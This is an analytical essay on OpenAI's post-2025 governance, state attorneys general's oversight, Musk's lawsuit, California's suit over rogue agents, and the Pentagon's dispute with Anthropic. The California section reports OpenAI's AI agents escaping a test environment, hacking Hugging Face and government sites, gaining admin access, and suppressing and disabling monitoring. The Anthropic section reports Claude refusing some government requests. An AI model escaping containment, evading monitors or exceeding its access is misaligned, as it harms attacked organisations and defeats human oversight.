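Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

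- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission as its charter defines it;
- a charter amendment that would remove the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weaken its Class N shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

This gives Bonta a right to notice but not a veto. He would have three weeks to study the change, and would then have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it. He may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review these four kinds of change. He could not use this provision to make the Foundation pay for a machine-learning specialist to check whether the SSC had been right to release a model.

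In return, Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had told him everything material. Under paragraph 23, the deal does not affect either side's rights in any other transaction or lawsuit, and in paragraph 28 the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". Bonta was therefore free to take OpenAI to court over other matters, as he did over its safety practices in November 2026.

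### How Delaware's conditions compare

Jennings obtained nearly the same conditions as California. The two offices had worked together, and Not For Private Gain's footnotes pair most of Delaware's paragraphs with California's. Under both documents, the Foundation appoints the directors, only the mission may be considered in safety decisions, and the SSC can halt a release. Delaware's document is the attorney general's own statement, whereas California's is a signed agreement that names the San Francisco court where the parties must settle disputes.

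California also used its memorandum to keep both headquarters in the state, and its opening pages include praise for the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings. Bonta listed the company's commitment to stay among his achievements in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Keeping an employer in California has little to do with protecting a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, and a state that wants a company to stay has a reason to be lenient with it. There is no evidence that this affected California's safety terms, which are as strict as Delaware's.

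Robert Weissman of Public Citizen thought both states had settled for too little. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It had arguably tried once, when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but it could not make the decision last. That history supports his doubts, but it is also a reason to examine what would happen if the directors tried again.

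### If the board dismissed the chief executive again

Suppose that in late 2026 several directors decide they can no longer trust Altman. He runs the PBC, so its board would decide whether to remove him. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on that board. If those nine are its only members and it decides by simple majority, five votes would remove him.

The two remaining Foundation directors are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Both sit on the SSC. They can attend meetings of the PBC's board but have no seat on it, so they cannot vote there on who runs the company. If only four of the other nine directors wanted to dismiss Altman, the vote at the PBC would fail. But those four, together with Kolter and Christiano, would have six of the Foundation's eleven votes, enough to replace the PBC directors who had supported him. The new board could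 then dismiss him. Like Anthropic's trust, the Foundation can change the company's leadership only by first changing the company's directors.

The directors' reason for removing Altman would affect what they could lawfully consider. If they thought he had misled them about a safety review, paragraph 8 would arguably apply, and they would have to ignore what his departure might cost investors. If they thought he was a poor manager, they could take that cost into account. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed his 2023 dismissal, attributed it to a loss of trust and not to safety, but later witnesses said the loss of trust was partly about safety. A court might have to decide whether a new dismissal was about safety before it could determine which duty the directors owed.

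Investors could retaliate by removing directors, but that would be hard. Removal required two-thirds of the shares, and the Foundation held 26% at the restructuring. If it opposed a removal, the other shareholders would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, and even then they could have removed only a third of the board that year. Employees could retaliate more easily by threatening to leave, as most of them did in 2023, because neither state's conditions prevent it.

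The board would not have to notify California if it dismissed the chief executive, because paragraph 19 covers only changes to who controls the PBC, its mission, the location of its headquarters or the Foundation's shares. Bonta's office might learn of the dismissal at its next quarterly meeting, but would more likely learn of it from the news.

Delaware's condition sounds broader but may not be. The Delaware Department of Justice says Jennings will receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which in everyday speech could include replacing the chief executive. But that phrase comes from a press release summarising the conditions. The underlying condition is paragraph 17 of Delaware's statement. Not For Private Gain matches it with California's paragraph 19 and describes both as covering transactions that reduce the Foundation's rights over the PBC. On that reading,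 Delaware would get no notice of a dismissal either.

Both attorneys general could still act afterwards. For example, either state could sue the directors if they had dismissed Altman to help a buyer take over the company cheaply, because that would have breached their duty to the charity. The states would have no case if the directors had merely misjudged him. The same duty limits directors who keep a chief executive. Not For Private Gain points out that an attorney general could, in principle, intervene if the Foundation failed to remove PBC directors who were undermining the mission.

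### The first year

In October 2026, campaigners marked the deal's first anniversary with an *OpenAI Report Card*. It appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, since it quotes the coalition's letter to Bonta and says its own writers wrote it. The campaigners oppose the restructuring and their grades are advocacy, but many of the facts behind the grades are easy to check.

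On board structure, the campaigners concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their intent. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its board. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Christiano to the Foundation's board only. The campaigners regard the timing as public relations because the appointment came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They may be right, but the appointment complied with the memorandum.

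Christiano is also unlikely to be a quiet board member. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models, and later worked on AI testing at the US Commerce Department. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

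The report card is less reliable on safety. Its summary says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the longer text spreads the closures over about two years, starting with the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024, well before the deal. The campaigners also claim that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and fund the SSC properly, but it contains no such clause. The PBC must, however, provide whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. The campaigners are still right to worry about staffing. Not For Private Gain had warned in 2025 that part-time directors could not oversee a company of thousands without full-time staff of their own.

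The campaigners also object to the financial interests of OpenAI's leaders. They point to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the deal, when Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held Cerebras shares. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that is an OpenAI partner. The memorandum does not forbid such interests, but it requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board. It lets that board decide which of its members are independent.

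OpenAI gives a more favourable account of the year. The OpenAI Foundation describes the SSC as governing safety and security practices across the whole group. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, credited the restructuring with giving the Foundation access to significant resources. Russell, in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*, reports that by April the Foundation had announced spending of about $1 billion a year on causes such as Alzheimer's research. This spending does not answer the campaigners' question of whether the Foundation can restrain the company.

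The most direct evidence would be a release that the SSC had stopped, but no such case is publicly known. OpenAI did hold back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users had set. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Both accounts present the delay as the company's own decision, and neither mentions the SSC.

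The committee may have been involved all the same. It has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to a TechCrunch report published in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) as *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Managers who expect the committee to refuse a model may withdraw it first, so an absence of refusals could mean either that the veto works or that the committee approves everything. The memorandum does not require the SSC to publish its decisions, and according to the same report Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's security incidents. Only Bonta and Jennings are well placed to find out, because they can ask at their regular meetings.

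The SSC is best known for its power to halt a model's release, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, before there was any release to halt. The committee also oversees development and can require other safety measures, so it had the authority to demand tighter controls on tests, but it would have had to know that the tests were dangerous.

### Musk's lawsuit and who may defend a charity

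Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

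A private person normally cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose. In California the attorney general can, and so can the charity's directors and officers and anyone with a contractual or property interest in its assets. The attorney general can also let a private person sue on the state's behalf as a "relator". Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for that status.

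Bonta's office refused Musk's request in April 2025. A supervising deputy, Caitlin Noble, wrote that the request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians (MLex, *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025). She thought Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use, and a relator should generally have no personal stake. Musk had tried to buy the nonprofit's assets, so her suspicion was reasonable. His lawyers asked the office to reconsider, and it declined in June (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*). Delaware did not join him either, though Jennings told the court she was investigating the restructuring (Mealey's, *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*).

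Musk pursued the lawsuit in his own name. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. In a letter in April 2026, shortly before the trial, the company asked both attorneys general to investigate him too, accusing him of working with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to undermine it. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter.

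On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI because he had filed it too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jurors accepted OpenAI's argument that the time limits had started running earlier. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

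The Decoder (2026) reported from the verdict form that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described the appeal as one he had vowed to bring. It is easy to confuse with an appeal that his company xAI had by then brought to the same court in a separate trade secrets case.

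OpenAI's victory therefore leaves open whether it respected its charitable purpose, a question no court has decided. Two attorneys general made the only official judgment on the restructuring when they decided not to object. They reached that decision in private negotiations, based on information that OpenAI supplied.

The case also shows how much depends on those two officials. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim over charitable assets, much longer than Musk had. Bonta also has no competing company, so a court would not suspect him of wanting the assets for himself. But if an attorney general decides not to sue, hardly anyone else can, and the beneficiaries cannot because they are the whole of humanity.

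### The campaign to reopen the deal

Critics who could not sue tried to persuade Bonta to reopen the agreement. On 6 May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition sent him a letter based on evidence from the trial, which was still going on. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they would gain personally, and that charitable assets might have gone to investors. It also cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board.

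The coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and for a review of whether the Foundation's governance protected it against conflicts of interest. The request for a valuation is hard to dismiss, because the public has never seen the figures needed to judge whether a 26% stake was a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up. The argument about Microsoft is weaker, because Britain's competition authority had already found that Microsoft had no decisive say over the board that replaced the 2023 board.

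Bonta cannot cancel the memorandum alone, because ending it requires the written consent of both sides. But his promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts. Coalition member Orson Aguilar, of LatinoProsperity, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had left out such facts. Proving this would require comparing the trial evidence with what OpenAI gave Bonta's office during the review. The memorandum does not list those documents, so outsiders cannot make the comparison. The agreement was still in force in October 2026.

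## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety practices

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. In July, hundreds of the company's AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the public internet and spent more than two days breaking into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and called it unprecedented. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, agreed and said it had felt "very weird", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

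### From a letter to a lawsuit

Other states moved before California. In early August, fifteen attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa wrote to Sam Altman and told OpenAI to keep all its material on the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) lists the states that signed and two further demands: that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the intrusion until it could show that such tests were safe. All fifteen were Republicans, and Bonta, a Democrat, did not sign.

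The demand to keep documents had some legal force, because a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve evidence, and OpenAI could hardly claim after this letter that it had not expected one. An attorney general cannot halt a company's research by letter, so the demand to stop testing was only informal pressure, though backed by a credible threat of a lawsuit. Pennsylvania's announcement also wrongly describes the experimental model as "released". OpenAI was still testing it, and consumer law is easier to apply to a product on sale than to an internal experiment.

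On 24 August, Steve Marshall of Alabama, one of the fifteen, went further by announcing a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry in the US Senate. Senators can demand documents and question witnesses in public, but they cannot fine a company or order it to change its tests. Meanwhile, the FTC had begun an inquiry into the whole industry.

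Bonta announced his own investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), released the next day. Some news reports say he served the subpoena in October. It covered the Hugging Face incident and other cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, said OpenAI looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

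Bonta sued 47 days later, which is quick for a state investigation of this size. He accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiries. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his complaint, in which he calls the company's answer a "smattering" of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. Both accounts could be true, since a company can give many briefings while handing over few documents.

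Suing gives Bonta a stronger way to get those documents. In discovery, the stage before a trial, each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. In an interview for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Daniel Ho, who teaches technology law at Stanford, named two possible benefits of the case, a fuller account of what happened and an order to improve safeguards. Myrow adds that the public may learn much less if the two sides settle before trial.

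### What the state alleges

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later. Bonta did not name Altman or any other executive. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs did name Altman in its lawsuit against OpenAI, one of several by states over harm to ChatGPT's users. California's lawsuit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

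Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into software repositories, websites and government databases. In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, they allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government sites. He says agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

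Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that he cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable the monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

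Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His public statement described these as "80 known incidents", including the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might mean anything from an agent briefly straying outside its instructions to one breaking into a government database. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Bonta's office says the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, and without those answers outsiders cannot tell how many were serious.

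### Unfair competition and public nuisance

Both of Bonta's claims rest on laws much older than modern AI. California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state can win by proving any one of these.

A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. Bonta needs to identify a statement definite enough to be false, but he does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anybody relied on its statements or lost money. A promise to take safety seriously is probably too vague. The state's best argument seems to concern OpenAI's oversight of its tests. If the company claimed that this oversight was constant, a judge can compare the claim with the records of who was watching and when.

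To show that a practice is unlawful, the state must show that it violated another law. The obvious candidate is California's ban on unauthorised computer access, but its main offences require a person to act knowingly, and OpenAI can answer that none of its staff knew what the agents were doing. "Unfair" is the loosest of the three terms, and California's courts have not agreed on a test for it in consumer cases. Some judges weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others look for a conflict with a policy already set out in legislation.

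A public nuisance harms health or obstructs the use of property, and affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta must prove that OpenAI caused the interference, that it was substantial, and that it was unreasonable, meaning that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. He argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. OpenAI will presumably want the judge to consider the value of its testing as a whole, since that includes finding out which models are dangerous.

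The state has difficulty showing that many people were affected, because the known victims are mostly organisations and many of their users may never have noticed anything. Bonta therefore relies partly on possible future harm, such as attacks on power grids or hospitals. Courts can restrain a threatened nuisance, but they expect good evidence that the threat is real.

Prosecutors have tried to extend nuisance law before, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in old houses, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids. Both cases concerned products that the manufacturers had already sold. OpenAI was running the agents itself, which is closer to a traditional nuisance, such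 as a factory's fumes drifting over its neighbours.

The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the Foundation and the PBC would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a judge might count every misleading communication separately, as a California appeals court did in 2022 when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those would be hard to calculate because a failed test earns nothing directly, though the state could argue that the company brought products to market sooner by skimping on safeguards.

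### Whether the company's culture was to blame

Bonta called the attack the predictable result of an "internal culture" at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He can win without proving this, because if OpenAI misled the public about its oversight, its reasons for having too little of it do not matter. The explanation could still affect the remedy. A judge who thinks the break-in was an accident may order a repair, while one who blames how OpenAI makes decisions has grounds for a broader order.

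The public evidence is consistent with Bonta's explanation but does not prove it. OpenAI's engineers took two months to understand the unauthorised traffic, which could mean that the company was running tests faster than it could supervise them, or that competent people were confused by a new kind of failure. Bonta also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps to show that it knew of the danger, but not that anyone traded safety for growth. Better evidence would be a document showing that a manager refused to pay for a more secure test environment, or that an executive overrode a warning to keep to a launch date. No such document is publicly known, though one could emerge in discovery.

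Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This is a weak legal defence, because a prosecutor can sue one company without suing the others, and a danger that every laboratory knows about is foreseeable.

Anthropic's record is a much better answer to the claim about culture, because Anthropic has a different board and a reputation for caution, and its models still broke into real organisations' systems. If companies with different cultures have similar accidents, the cause may lie in the technology or in the competition between them. Anthropic's four cases and OpenAI's 80 are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations while OpenAI counted losses of control.

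OpenAI also points out that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. These steps are to its credit, but a company's behaviour after a scandal is weak evidence of how it behaved before. Reuters notes that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Bonta would have a stronger case if he claimed only that OpenAI let its tests become more dangerous faster than it improved its monitoring.

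### What a judge could order

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge can make whatever orders are necessary to stop a prohibited practice from recurring. A judge can also order a company to end a nuisance. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

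A court order on these technical matters would soon affect how OpenAI is managed. Suppose the judge ruled that the company could test a model with strong hacking abilities only while someone who could stop the test was watching. OpenAI would have to give that person authority over researchers with deadlines, pay for night staff and decide which executive is told about each stoppage. Directors who knowingly let the company ignore the order could be liable under Caremark.

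An order can also change a company's board directly, as Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC did. The FTC had accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. The settlement limited what Mark Zuckerberg, the controlling shareholder, could decide alone. Facebook had to pay $5 billion and set up an independent privacy committee of its board, and Zuckerberg had to certify regularly that the company was complying.

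But Facebook agreed to those terms, and a judge who imposes an order after a trial has less freedom. The order must address the violations the state has proved, and it must be clear enough for the company to know whether it is complying. A judge would be very unlikely to use either of Bonta's claims to dismiss Altman, choose directors or rearrange OpenAI's shares. The court has no technical staff to judge whether a test environment is secure, so it would have to rely on competing expert witnesses or appoint an independent monitor.

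A halt to development would be even harder to justify if better monitoring could solve the problem, but some campaigners want one anyway. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes a case that nonprofits including Public Citizen brought in San Francisco against OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Anthropic a week before Bonta sued. The nonprofits argue that the state's law on unfair business practices allows a court to block further development of advanced models. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

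California has a financial reason to go easy on the AI industry. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which weakens the suspicion that California would never confront OpenAI for fear of losing it. His use of the Unfair Competition Law may also help him against the federal government. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, but the Unfair Competition Law is harder to block because it applies to every kind of business.

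### Why Bonta did not sue under the memorandum

Bonta already had a safety agreement with OpenAI, the memorandum of October 2025. He did not sue for breach of it, and press accounts of the complaint do not mention it, but parts of the memorandum fit his allegations well. OpenAI had promised his office timely information about its operations, and he now accuses it of withholding information. The memorandum also requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety, and he says the company puts growth first. If the directors themselves put growth first when they decided how to run the tests, they broke the agreement.

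However, Bonta would have to prove such a breach by showing what the directors considered, or whether they considered the tests at all. He needs only OpenAI's public statements and the facts about its testing to prove deception. The Unfair Competition Law also carries penalties, whereas the usual remedy for breaking an agreement of this kind is a court order to comply with it.

A case based on the memorandum would have a judge look further into how the company is run. Bonta has kept the option of using it to ask whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee knew about the tests, and whether it had the information and staff to stop them.

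Suing the Foundation is awkward for Bonta because any money it pays would come out of the charitable assets he is supposed to protect. He probably included the Foundation because an order against the PBC alone would not bind the committee.

On 22 November Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first response was not due before mid-December. OpenAI may well file a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a claim even if every allegation is true. A demurrer is more likely to defeat the nuisance claim than the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

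## The US government's disputes with Anthropic

California accuses OpenAI of controlling its models too loosely, but earlier in 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for being too strict. The company would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against two new Anthropic models. Neither department tried to change who ran Anthropic, but both opposed its leadership's decisions, the Pentagon about which uses to allow and the Commerce Department about which models to release.

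### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 without treating Anthropic's limits on its use as a danger. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

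The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon and uses the title secretary of war, ordered his staff to put such a clause in every contract for AI services.

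Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He said he was describing how the models behaved, not questioning how the Pentagon ran its operations, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Anthropic also maintained that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors were probably free to put that purpose ahead of a $200 million contract.

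Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. The government has not disputed the account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was there. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to make it provide Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

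Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and called the people at the company "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He told his department to designate the company and banned military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his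 staff, which a news site published the following week.

### The supply chain laws

On 3 March Hegseth formalized the designation under two statutes that let the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of sensitive systems. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) more broadly covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Both statutes required Hegseth to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

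His evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, whose main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. Anthropic answered that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon is running it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before use. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It relied instead on the possibility that Anthropic would hide a change in a future model, but conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than other companies' models.

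Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If they said this, his alarm is understandable, because a commander would not want to phone a supplier during an attack. But the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by using another company's model for those two purposes.

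The memo's weakest passage was its complaint that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which made the designation look like a punishment for criticism. Michael also undermined the case for the designation when he emailed Amodei on 4 March, the morning after Hegseth had formally declared Anthropic a risk, to say they were "very close" to an agreement.

### Why the courts disagreed

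Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges to FASCSA orders go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin heard the rest of the case. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges filed briefs in support of Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

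On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government said it had objected only to Anthropic's contract terms. But Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while officials praised its work, and nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

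Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting without giving it a chance to respond. Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models if anyone had asked. She held that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252's definition, which requires an adversary. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

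On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the statute's sense, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

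The DC Circuit majority noted that Claude had refused some requests from government users. It thought the Pentagon had reason to worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that Anthropic had since resolved those refusals.

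The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion, because FASCSA does not require an adversary. But the courts disagree about the Constitution. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) highlights this holding. The majority also held that Anthropic had received due process, because the Pentagon notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

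Lin has the stronger argument about speech, because Michael's memo lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. She also read a government filing as a concession that accepting the clause alone would not have spared Anthropic the designation, since officials would still have feared secret changes to the model. If she is right, Anthropic's refusal of the clause cannot fully explain the designation.

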